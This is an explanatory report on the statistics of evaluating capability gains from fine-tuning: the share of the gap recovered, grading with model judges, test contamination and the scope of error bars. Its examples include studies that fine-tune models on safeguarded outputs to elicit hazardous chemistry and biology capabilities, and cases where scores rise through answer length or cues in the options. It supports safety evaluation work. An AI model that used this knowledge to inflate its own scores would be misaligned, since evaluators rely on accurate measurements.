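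A tiny positive gap is arguably more dangerous, because the formula still returns a number that looks legitimate. On a mathematics test in the same study, the baseline was 1 point below the ceiling, and a fine-tuned model that lost 2.4 points got a share of −243 per cent. On task D in the table above, where the gap is much larger, a loss of 5 points gives −10 per cent.

An evaluator who finds a negative gap should first check whether the reference model refused questions. If it did not, the reference model isn't actually stronger on that task, and the evaluator should report the three scores without the share.

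### What a stronger reference does

The reference score appears only in the denominator, so raising it always moves the share towards zero. Suppose a new frontier model that scores 100 on task A replaces the old reference, which scored 60. The gap grows from 40 points to 80, and the share falls from 50 to 25 per cent, although the fine-tuned model still scores 40.

Guo and Yang report results for two large models that had the same baseline score of 5.8 on the mathematics test. One gained 0.4 points and had a ceiling of 7.4, and the other gained 1.6 points and had a ceiling of 12.6. Each gain is about 24 per cent of the gap between baseline and ceiling, so the shares alone do not show that the second gain is four times as large.

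Burns and colleagues saw a related pattern on chess puzzles. With the supervisor held fixed, a larger student model had a larger gap to close and closed a smaller share of it. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the share could fall as they added labelled training data, even though the trained model's error was also falling. The extra data also improved the comparison models.

A lower baseline usually raises the share. If the baseline score drops by d points while F and S stay the same, the share becomes (gain + d) / (gap + d), which is higher than before whenever the original share was below 100 per cent. This is why the share in the earlier example was 25 per cent with the non-refusing baseline and 75 per cent with the one that refused every question.

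The gain in points can also shrink while its share of the gap between baseline and ceiling stays almost the same, because the gap shrinks too. Lang and colleagues trained one large model on science questions under two different supervisors, with a ceiling of 93.4 in both cases. Under the weaker supervisor, the model gained 13.2 points over a baseline of 64.7, which was 46 per cent of the gap. Under the stronger one, it gained 4.3 points over a baseline of 83.8, or 45 per cent of the gap.

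The share can still measure how close a model has come to a particular rival, but it is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning added and a poor basis for comparing studies that used different references. A developer could also make a worrying result look better by waiting a few months and dividing by a larger gap.

### Averaging over tasks

Evaluators usually want one figure for a whole test, and the order of the calculation makes a large difference. For the same scores, averaging the four shares in the table gives (50 + 25 + 200 − 10) / 4, or about 66 per cent, while dividing the average gain (8.75 points) by the average gap (33.75 points) gives 26 per cent.

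Almost all of the disagreement between the two measures comes from task C. Without it, the average share drops from 66 to 22 per cent, while the average gain divided by the average gap drops only from 26 to 19 per cent.

The two methods weight the tasks differently. A simple average of the shares counts each task equally, so C gets a quarter of the weight. Dividing the average gain by the average gap gives an average of the shares weighted by each task's gap. The gaps add up to 135 points, so C gets 5/135 of the weight, or about 4 per cent, while D gets 37 per cent. A point gained on C raises the simple average eight times as much as a point gained on A, but the two points count the same in the weighted average.

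The weighted version is better for most purposes. It measures how much of the total distance to the reference fine-tuning covered, and one task with a tiny gap cannot dominate it. However, it requires the tasks to share a scale, since averaging a percentage with a score out of ten would make no sense. It also gives most weight to the tasks where the reference is furthest ahead, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

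Burns and colleagues instead took the median over their 22 language tasks. The median share in the table is 37.5 per cent, halfway between A and B, and it would be the same if C's share were 2,000 per cent. This is useful when extreme values are mostly noise, but the median can also stay the same when a model makes a large, real advance on one important task. Some evaluators drop tasks with small gaps, which removes the instability but changes what the test covers.

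### What to report with each figure

Readers need the baseline score to interpret a raw gain, because a rise from 20 to 30 doesn't mean the same as a rise from 85 to 95. They also need the score expected from guessing, the number of tasks and, for hazardous material, how often each model refused.

A relative gain needs the same information, plus a statement of whether it refers to right answers, wrong answers or the margin above guessing. If the baseline is close to zero, it's better to leave out the relative gain and give the number of additional tasks the model solved.

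Of these measures, the share of the gap recovered most needs the starting and reference scores reported with it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) reported recovering about 40 per cent of the gap on eight hazardous chemistry tasks. That figure alone could describe a model that went from 10 to 14 against a reference of 20, or from 10 to 42 against a reference of 90.

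Readers therefore need W, F and S for every task, the exact version of the reference model and the date of the run, and the averaging method. They can calculate the share from the three scores, but not the reverse. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines PGR but reports test accuracy instead, on the grounds that accuracy gives a more detailed picture. Lang and colleagues and Guo and Yang print both, which takes only an extra column.

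The report should also say how the evaluator chose which fine-tuned version to describe. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at its best point, as judged by the correct answers, raised the median share on language tasks by about 15 points compared with the end of training. They treated this as cheating because their setting assumed the correct answers were unavailable. In a fine-tuning evaluation, the evaluator normally has the answers, so choosing a version this way is legitimate if the final score comes from separate questions.

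For a release decision, the same table should also include the remaining distance, S − F. This is 30 points on task B and 55 on task D, while on task C the fine-tuned model is 5 points ahead of the reference. A fair one-line summary of the invented results would be that fine-tuning raised the average score from 42.5 to 51.25, against 76.25 for the reference, and that the fine-tuned model's score fell on one task and exceeded the reference's on another. This gives a very different impression from "66 per cent of the gap recovered".

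## Scoring answers to specialised technical tasks

The accuracy of the scores W, F and S depends on how accurately the answers are marked. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but a page of technical explanation needs a grader that can understand it. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly use another language model.

Marking errors do the most harm when they affect the baseline and the fine-tuned model differently. Fine-tuning can easily produce such errors, because it changes the layout and length of a model's answers as well as what it knows. An error that affects every model equally does little harm. If a grader gives each model 5 points too many, the gain and the gap stay the same.

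### Multiple choice

A higher score on a multiple-choice test shows that the model picks the right option more often. Scoring takes little effort, and two evaluators marking the same answers will get the same result. But the options contain clues to the answer. For instance, the right one may be worded more carefully than the others or be the odd one out.

*Deep Ignorance* tested three models on the biology part of WMDP, a public test of knowledge that could be relevant to weapons, showing them the four options for each question but not the question itself. Guessing would score 25 per cent, but the models scored between 50 and 55. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent guessers would do so on about 20. When shown the questions as well as the options, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72 per cent on the full test and 65 per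 cent on the remaining 868 questions.

Some of that 7-point drop probably occurs because removing the 405 questions also removes many easy ones. Models can also answer from the options alone without cheating, by working out what the question must have been. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, separates this from exploiting a pattern in the options. It has the models write down the question they inferred, and flags the item only if they chose correctly while inferring the wrong question.

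Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions using cues in the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small model only the options from MMLU-Pro, a general test with ten options per question. The model scored 23 per cent before fine-tuning and 41 per cent after being fine-tuned on the options alone. A model that can see the questions need not rely on such cues, so the result shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could have this effect. An evaluator can check for it by testing the baseline and fine-tuned models on the options alone. If the fine-tuned model does much better there too, its gain on the full test is suspect.

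Familiarity with the format seems to affect scores less when models have already seen many multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* trained two models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with the relevant biology filtered out, and each gained only about 2 points on the 868 harder questions. Answers that the scoring program cannot read can have a larger effect, as they probably did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' school science results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the American company's first open-weight model, describes testing software that told models to reply with a placeholder beginning with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign from every model's answers before marking.

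Several biology tests use a stricter format. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Guessing hardly helps, but the all-or-nothing rule magnifies small improvements. Suppose a question has six statements and a model judges each one independently. Raising its accuracy per statement by 10 points, from 80 to 90 per cent, would raise the share of questions it gets right by 27 points, from 26 to 53 per cent.

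### Short answers

Short-answer questions remove the clues that multiple-choice options give. The model writes a short answer, and a grader decides whether it matches a reference answer. A higher score shows that the model can produce the expected answer unaided, which is closer to what a user would need from it than choosing from a list.

Chandak and colleagues compared the formats on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check which written answers are right. They measured each format's agreement with the program's verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. A small grader with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the reference answers. Multiple-choice versions of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it could not solve on its own. The reference answer mattered more than the grader's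 size. DeepSeek V3, several hundred times larger, reached 0.98 with the reference answers and 0.72 without them.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found much the same with questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six model graders marked the same answers to 12 questions with different amounts of guidance. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than between graders. Reliability was 0.880 with the full marking scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer. When the graders had neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by about 7 per cent of full marks. The study had no human raters, so it shows mainly that the graders agreed with one another. They did pass a basic check, giving blank sheets zero and the official answers nearly full marks.

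The format suits only questions with one right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions in their two natural-language tests, largely because they were too vague without their multiple-choice options. Graders can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3 per cent of answers. In nearly all the other cases, the grader rejected answers that the humans accepted, some of which were true but not specific enough. With a grader like this, fine-tuning could raise a model's score just by teaching it to give more specific answers.

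Evaluators can also hide the options from the model and calculate which one it rates as the most probable continuation of the question. This "cloze" format needs no written answer and no grader. On the WMDP biology questions that suited this format, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored only 46 per cent. A low cloze score may reflect the format more than the model's knowledge. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that the agreement between cloze scores and correct marking was only 0.07, barely better than chance.

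### Checklists of expected points

Long answers rarely have a single reference answer to match, so evaluators write a list of points that a good answer should contain, often called a rubric, and the grader checks which ones appear. One example is World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test that Reflection ran on its model. Experts wrote a rubric for each of its 96 questions, covering required content and relevant scientific errors. Three open-weight models then graded every answer, and the majority vote decided the result.

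Model graders can mark answers against a checklist about as consistently as experts do. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts mark the same answers to 101 professional tasks. Chance-corrected agreement with the experts was about 0.60 for two of the three model graders, compared with 0.589 among the experts themselves. The marking rules also affect agreement considerably. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between graders and humans was 0.72 to 0.76 when each item was marked as met or not met. Allowing partial credit lowered it by roughly 20 points.

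Model graders can also be much more generous than experts. In *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers research questions from 75 fields, a model grader marked 26.0 per cent of checklist items as completely covered, while experts marked 12.3 per cent. If a grader accepts vague mentions, fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it to make more of them.

An accurately marked checklist can still be a poor measure of quality, because errors that are not on the list do not lower the score. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, the chemistry study from January 2026, tested this by planting mistakes in good answers. The score on a keyword checklist fell for only 10.5 per cent of the mistakes. The researchers also had experts compare 120 pairs of answers. The checklist favoured the same answer as the experts in 75 per cent of pairs, and choosing the longer answer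 did so in 72 per cent, a difference of only about four pairs.

This does not contradict *PRBench*, where the graders only had to agree on whether particular points were present, not on whether an answer with those points would work. A checklist that penalises likely errors, as World-Class Biology's rubrics do, should catch more of them than a list of keywords, though its writers still have to anticipate the errors.

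### Side-by-side comparison

A grader can also score each answer by comparing it with reference answers to the same task. The references have to be the same for every model, or the scores will not be comparable. They also have to be good enough that the baseline does not easily beat them, because otherwise the scores have little room to rise.

In the chemistry study, this kind of grading did much better than the checklist. It agreed with experts on 88 per cent of the 120 pairs, but it lowered the score for only 50.9 per cent of planted mistakes. A single mistake can make a technical answer useless, so a high score is weak evidence that following the answer would succeed. Scores are stronger evidence that one model's answers are better than another's.

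Telling a good answer from a terrible one is easier than ranking two decent ones, and a small gain from fine-tuning mostly produces comparisons of the harder kind. In Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 physicians, each working in their own specialty, made 1,156 direct comparisons between answers from four AI systems, without fixed references. Three frontier models then made the same comparisons.

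The three grader models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), the graders averaged 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20. Combining them into a panel gave −0.07, worse than the best grader alone. With only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours changes the score by 0.33, so the exact values mean little. The disagreement still matters because a fine-tuning evaluation needs the order of three models.

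### Checking the grader

One reason for these failures is that models tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 positions, and showing the graders the names reduced it slightly, so the style of the answers is a more likely cause than the names. The researchers had not finished a physician review, so they measured the bias against the other models' rankings rather than the actual quality of the answers.

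In a fine-tuning evaluation, this bias can distort the share of the gap recovered. If the reference model is also the grader, its own score will probably be too high, which lowers the share. Fine-tuning may also move a model's style towards or away from styles the grader scores more highly.

Ansari and colleagues found the bias just as large with a rubric of general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, as without one. Lin, by contrast, found no preference for a grader's own model family when graders had a question-specific marking scheme, and Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in answer matching. Graders' own preferences seem to affect scores less when they know the right answer.

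Researchers often defend a model grader by showing that it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another. This standard can be easy to meet when experts disagree. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts' scores for 72 research ideas correlated with one another at 0.57, and a frontier model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. The exception was soundness, which matters most in a technical answer and on which the experts agreed least. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a model agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time when comparing research reports, while the experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and agreement by chance would be 50 per cent.

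A grader that works on one kind of answer may also fail on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, a model grader's marks for the correctness of the result had a correlation with a human's of 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by models. Evaluators should therefore check the grader on answers from both the baseline and the fine-tuned model, and compare its errors on the two. Ordinary error bars usually don't include this kind of error.

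### Answer length

Fine-tuning often changes how much a model writes. Longer answers can cover more checklist points, and they tend to look more thorough when compared with shorter ones. Suppose a baseline model covers 8 of 20 expected points in 300 words, and the fine-tuned model covers 12 in 600 words. If the baseline covers 11 when asked for 600 words, three of the four extra points came from length.

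Answer length is strongly associated with score in some expert fields. After controlling for which model wrote each answer, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a score 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale and a rank 1.31 places higher. A longer answer may contain more information, so this does not prove that the graders rewarded padding. Lin found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, but that models that wrote more did not score higher overall. He concluded that the graders were not rewarding length itself.

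Human experts may also favour longer answers. The experts in the chemistry study preferred the longer answer in 72 per cent of pairs. In Feng and colleagues' study, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that, on one set of student essays, human scores correlated more strongly with length (0.71) than a model's scores did (0.39). Agreement with experts therefore cannot rule out a length bias.

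Evaluators can correct for length statistically. *NoeVera* (2026), a study of AI research systems, estimated what each system would have scored at a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment was below 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale and changed no rankings. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a more general method that estimates a grader's biases and the models' performance together, but demonstrates it only on simulated data.

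However, adjusting scores for length can remove credit for real knowledge. A model that has learned three more steps of a procedure needs more words to describe them, and the adjustment may discount some of those words as padding. Asking both models for answers of the same length is usually better, because it tests whether the baseline could have said as much with more room. Scores without any length control are also worth reporting, since a user could ask for longer answers.

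### Overlap between training and test questions

A fine-tuned model may have seen the test in its training data. Specialist fields have little good public material, and test writers often draw on the same sources as the people who collect training data. A training document that contains the answer can raise the score as much as a copy of the question.

Overlap between the test questions and the fine-tuning data inflates the measured gain because it usually affects the fine-tuned model more than the baseline. Suppose 20 of 100 test questions also appear in the fine-tuning data. If the model gains 50 points on those and 5 on the other 80, the overall gain is 14 points. An evaluator who wants to know how much fine-tuning helps on new problems should report the 5-point gain.

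The simplest precaution is to keep the test questions out of training. Wallace and colleagues did this in their cybersecurity tests of gpt-oss by reserving the professional-level challenges for the final evaluation. They reported no fine-tuned scores on the easier levels they had trained on. Web access creates a similar problem at test time, because a model can look up a published solution. The researchers blocked sites known to hold solutions and saw no cheating through the browser.

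Overlap between a test and a model's pre-training data is harder to rule out, since few outsiders know what the model was trained on, but comparing the training cutoff with the test's release date can help. *Deep Ignorance* included one model in its options-only test because the model's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public. The model's success could not easily have come from memorising the test.

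A model's training data may include a test's source material even when the questions are new. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on 96 published laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. The model is given the protocol and has to extend or modify it, so remembering the text is of limited use. But the training data may also include other scientists' discussions of the same methods.

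OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in the gpt-oss study, to avoid public sources as far as possible. Biologists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used in the lab and that were not available online. A protocol could draw on a publication only if the expert had significantly changed several steps. For each protocol, the expert wrote three short-answer questions in which someone performs a step wrongly and the model has to work out the mistake from the result. The questions focus on practical details that scientists tend to learn by doing the work.

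The experts submitted more than 100 protocols. After a quality check, OpenAI kept 52, which gave 156 questions. Twelve other biologists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience each took a shorter version with one question per protocol. OpenAI tested the models on the same 52 questions and used the 80th percentile of these biologists' scores as its threshold.

Memorisation is much less likely to explain a gain on questions like these than a gain on a public test. The drawback is that the test is small. Each of the 52 questions is worth almost 2 percentage points, and the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of two or three of them. Outsiders also cannot check the quality of unpublished questions, but if OpenAI published them, the questions could end up in the next model's training data.

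## What the standard errors cover and leave out

A model rarely gets the same score twice, even when the marking is perfect. It can answer the same question differently each time, and another set of questions would have been a little easier or harder. Evaluators usually report this uncertainty as a standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. A standard error covers only the sources of randomness included in its calculation, and in a fine-tuning evaluation it can leave out some of the largest.

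### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas. He treats the n questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar questions. The standard error of the average score is then

SE = √(variance of the question scores / n)

The variance is roughly the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the proportion right and n is the number of questions. A score of 42 out of 100 therefore has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

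A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which is about 32 to 52 per cent here. If evaluators drew many sets of 100 questions and built an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true average over the whole supply of questions. Statisticians call the percentage that actually contain it the coverage.

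The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the average of many independent scores well but the average of a few less well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the effect by simulating 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is fairly small, but it was larger on shorter tests.

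The formula fails more seriously when scores are close to 0 or 100 per cent. If a model gets 0 of 20 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is also zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model could never answer such a question. The same happens if the model refuses every question. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a long-established alternative for right-or-wrong scores. For 0 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 16 per cent, which much better reflects the uncertainty that remains after 20 failures.

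### Related questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. A model that understands a protocol will probably do well on all three, so the 156 questions carry less information than 156 unrelated ones would.

Statisticians call a group of related questions a cluster. Miller recommends a standard error that allows for clusters:

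SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If a model scores above its average on both questions, or below it on both, the product is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

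Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. DROP's questions therefore gave only as much precision as about a ninth as many independent questions would. The factor was 1.88 on a test that repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages and only 1.10 on another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without calculating it.

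*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals can be much too narrow when many test problems come from the same template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 school mathematics problems from a collection with many variants of each template, and scored one small model on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99 to 51 per cent.

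Methods that allow for clusters helped, but they can estimate the variation between sources only from the sources on the test. With ten templates, resampling whole templates produced intervals that covered the true score 85 per cent of the time. Qiu also drew sets of 40 programming tasks from a test based on 12 software repositories. Resampling whole repositories covered the true score 53 per cent of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository contains no variation between repositories to measure.

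Qiu got better results by taking the missing information from earlier evaluations. He multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the proportion of the variation in question scores that lies between sources. For ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.74, the factor is about 2.8. This brought coverage on the concentrated tests back to between 93 and 98 per cent. But when a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage on the ten-template test was only 76 per cent, so the correction may be unreliable for hazardous-capability evaluations that allow many attempts.

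### The error in a gain

Both scores in a gain, F for the fine-tuned model and W for the baseline, contain random error. If only the two totals and their standard errors are available, Miller combines them like this:

SE(F − W) = √(SE_F² + SE_W²)

If a model scores 42 on a set of 100 questions before fine-tuning and 60 after, the gain of 18 points has a standard error of about 7.0 and a 95% interval from 4 to 32.

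This calculation does not account for both models taking the same test. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between them. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's score from the fine-tuned model's score on each question and applies the ordinary formula to the n differences. Suppose both models get the same 37 questions right, the fine-tuned model alone gets another 23, the baseline alone gets 5, and both fail on the other 35. The gain is still 18 points, but its standard error falls to 5.0 and the interval narrows to between 8 and 28. An unpaired comparison would need about twice as many questions to reach the same precision.

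Miller also gives a version for people who have only summary figures:

SE(paired) = √(SE_F² + SE_W² − 2r × SE_F × SE_W)

where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores, about 0.5 in the example. He recommends that reports include r, because outsiders cannot work it out from the totals. For related questions, the evaluator can apply the clustering formula to the differences.

A model and its fine-tuned version should usually have highly correlated scores on the same questions, since one was trained from the other. But if the baseline refuses mostly the questions that the fine-tuned model answers well, the correlation may be close to zero or even negative, in which case pairing will not narrow the interval.

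*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging several answers to each question can reduce the standard error of the difference between two models. On a programming test with 164 tasks, that standard error was about 6 points for two typical models with neither technique, about 4 points with either one alone, and 1 or 2 points with both.

### These questions, or questions like them

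Averaging repeated answers reduces only part of the error. Wang divides the total variance into prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With k answers to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / k) / n

As k grows, the prediction noise shrinks towards zero and the data noise stays.

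Whether the data noise belongs in the error bar depends on what the score is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider range of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

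Suppose a model answers each of 50 questions ten times and, as Miller assumes, its chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. The standard error is 1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.5 points for generalized accuracy. With 100 answers per question, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 4.1 points for generalized accuracy.

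Treating the 500 answers as 500 independent questions is a common mistake. It gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is wrong for both kinds of accuracy. Miller warns against pooling answers this way because ten answers to one question are a cluster.

Another shortcut is to run the whole test several times and report how much the total score varies. Wang notes that this measures only prediction noise, because every run uses the same questions. Leaving out data noise may not matter much when the two models are very similar. Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons, and about six times as large for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on programming tasks. This may not hold if fine-tuning has made a model very different from its baseline.

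Making the model always choose its most probable answer is a poor substitute for averaging. A question the model would get right 60 per cent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and in one of Miller's examples this triples the variance between questions. The results may not be repeatable either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used this method twice to compare a baseline with one of its fine-tuned versions, with matching recorded settings. The fine-tuned version's rate of unsafe answers was 3.0 points higher than the baseline's in one comparison and 5.5 points lower in the other. For their main results, they used eight ordinary answers per prompt instead.

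Keller and colleagues recommend stating the statistical model openly, and demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. On results from 22 frontier models, these methods often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average score hides. A group of AI models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table set, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator could therefore improve the logic estimate more by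 collecting repeated answers, and the table estimate more by writing new questions.

It also helps when a caption states what the standard errors cover. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents diagnose faults in telephone and data networks, labels its standard errors as reflecting variation across tasks, not across runs. The best agent scored 47.6 ± 4.5 per cent on 126 fault-finding tasks, and the 4.5 matches Miller's formula for right-or-wrong answers. Because each task was attempted only once, the differences between task scores also include luck in the individual attempts, so the error bar covers slightly more than variation across tasks.

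### The training run and the grader

Fine-tuning the same model on the same material with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training) can also change its score. The formulas so far assume a fixed fine-tuned model, so they leave out this variation.

Latif and colleagues fine-tuned a small open-weight model to give fewer unsafe answers and found that the rate fell by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6. They describe the interval as covering "fixed checkpoints with one training seed per model" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). The interval accounts for variation in prompts and answers, but not for variation between training runs, which they couldn't estimate because they trained each model only once. If repeating the training typically moved a score by 4 points, a score with a published standard error of 3 would have a total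 error of 5, since independent errors combine as √(3² + 4²).

Variation between training runs matters when estimating what other people could achieve with the released weights, but not when deciding what to do with one particular fine-tuned model. Other people's runs will also vary, and they can train several versions and keep the best, so a single run is more likely to underestimate than overestimate what a persistent group could achieve.

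The choice of grader can cause a larger error than the choice of questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model graders mark 141 answers from a safety test. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the grading prompt alone contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Adding questions does not reduce the variance from overall strictness, so with one grader the ordinary confidence interval narrows even though the score may still be several points off.

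In this example and one other, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than errors that included these sources. Averaging over three graders and three prompt wordings roughly halved the error in the safety example, but cost nine times as much.

Those figures probably exaggerate the problem when measuring a gain, because strictness that affects both models equally cancels out. Three graders are also a very small sample for estimating how much graders vary. Averaging over graders cannot remove an error they all share. Only a comparison with expert marking or known answers can reveal such an error.

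### The published error for the average share

The share of the gap recovered, (F − W) / (S − W), also depends on the reference score S. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* is unusual in giving a full formula for its standard error. The researchers collected several answers from each model on every task. They turned each of the fine-tuned model's scores into a share, using the average baseline and reference scores for that task. They then averaged the shares within each task and took the simple average over the K tasks. The standard error of the result is

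SE = (1/K) × √(Σ σ²/n)

where n is the number of answers from the fine-tuned model on a task and σ² is the variance of their shares. The sum runs over the tasks.

This formula accounts only for randomness in the fine-tuned model's answers and inconsistency in how the grader marks them. It treats the average scores of the baseline and the reference as exact, although the researchers estimated those from limited samples too. It treats the tasks as "strata", meaning groups that would be the same in every repetition of the study.

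The table compares this formula with the other error bars. "Choice of grader" means the effect of using a different grader, not one grader's inconsistency.

| Error bar | Repeated answers | Choice of tasks | Training run | Choice of grader | Measured W and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in one model's total over repeated runs | Yes | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Miller's formula for one score | Yes | Yes, if unrelated | No | No | Not applicable |
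| Clustered formula for one score | Yes | Yes, with enough sources | No | No | Not applicable |
| Paired formula for F − W | Yes | Yes, if unrelated | No | No | W only |
| Published formula for the average share | Yes, for F | No | No | No | No |
| Spread of the shares between tasks | Yes | Yes, if unrelated | No | No | Yes, if measured separately for each task |

The invented scores on the four harmless tasks A to D show how much these differences can matter. Suppose every average score has a standard error of 3 points. The researchers first drop any task whose gap is no more than four times the gap's standard error. That error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so a gap must exceed about 17 points for the task to be kept. Task C, with a gap of 5, is dropped, and the other three, with gaps of 40, 40 and 50, are kept.

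If W and S are exact, the error in a share is simply 3 divided by the gap. For task A that is 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. If W and S have errors of their own, textbook error propagation gives

SE(share) = √(SE_F² + (1 − share)² × SE_W² + share² × SE_S²) / gap

which assumes that the three errors are independent and small compared with the gap. For task A, the result is about 9.2 points.

| Task | Share of gap recovered | Standard error, W and S fixed | Standard error, W and S measured |
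|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| B | 25% | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| D | −10% | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| Average of the three | 22% | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Treating W and S as fixed therefore makes the standard error of the average about a quarter too small in this example. The filter limits the effect of this omission by removing the tasks where the gap is most uncertain. On task C, the gap is 5 points with a standard error of 4.2, so even the textbook formula would be useless. The omission also matters less when comparing two fine-tuned versions of the same model, because both shares use the same W and S and much of the error cancels.

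Leaving out the choice of tasks makes a far bigger difference. The three shares, 50, 25 and −10 per cent, have a standard deviation of about 30 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of about 17 points for their average, compared with 4 from the published formula. The 4-point error measures how much the average might change if the fine-tuned model answered the same three tasks again, while the 17-point error measures how much it might change with three other tasks of the same kind. Collecting more answers would bring the 4-point error close to zero but would barely affect the 17-point one.

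The scores support a fairly precise estimate for these three tasks but almost no conclusion about the field they came from, and even the larger figure understates that uncertainty. With only three tasks, the textbook multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval for tasks of this kind runs from about −53 to 97 per cent. This interval also assumes that the tasks were drawn at random, whereas evaluators usually choose them by hand.

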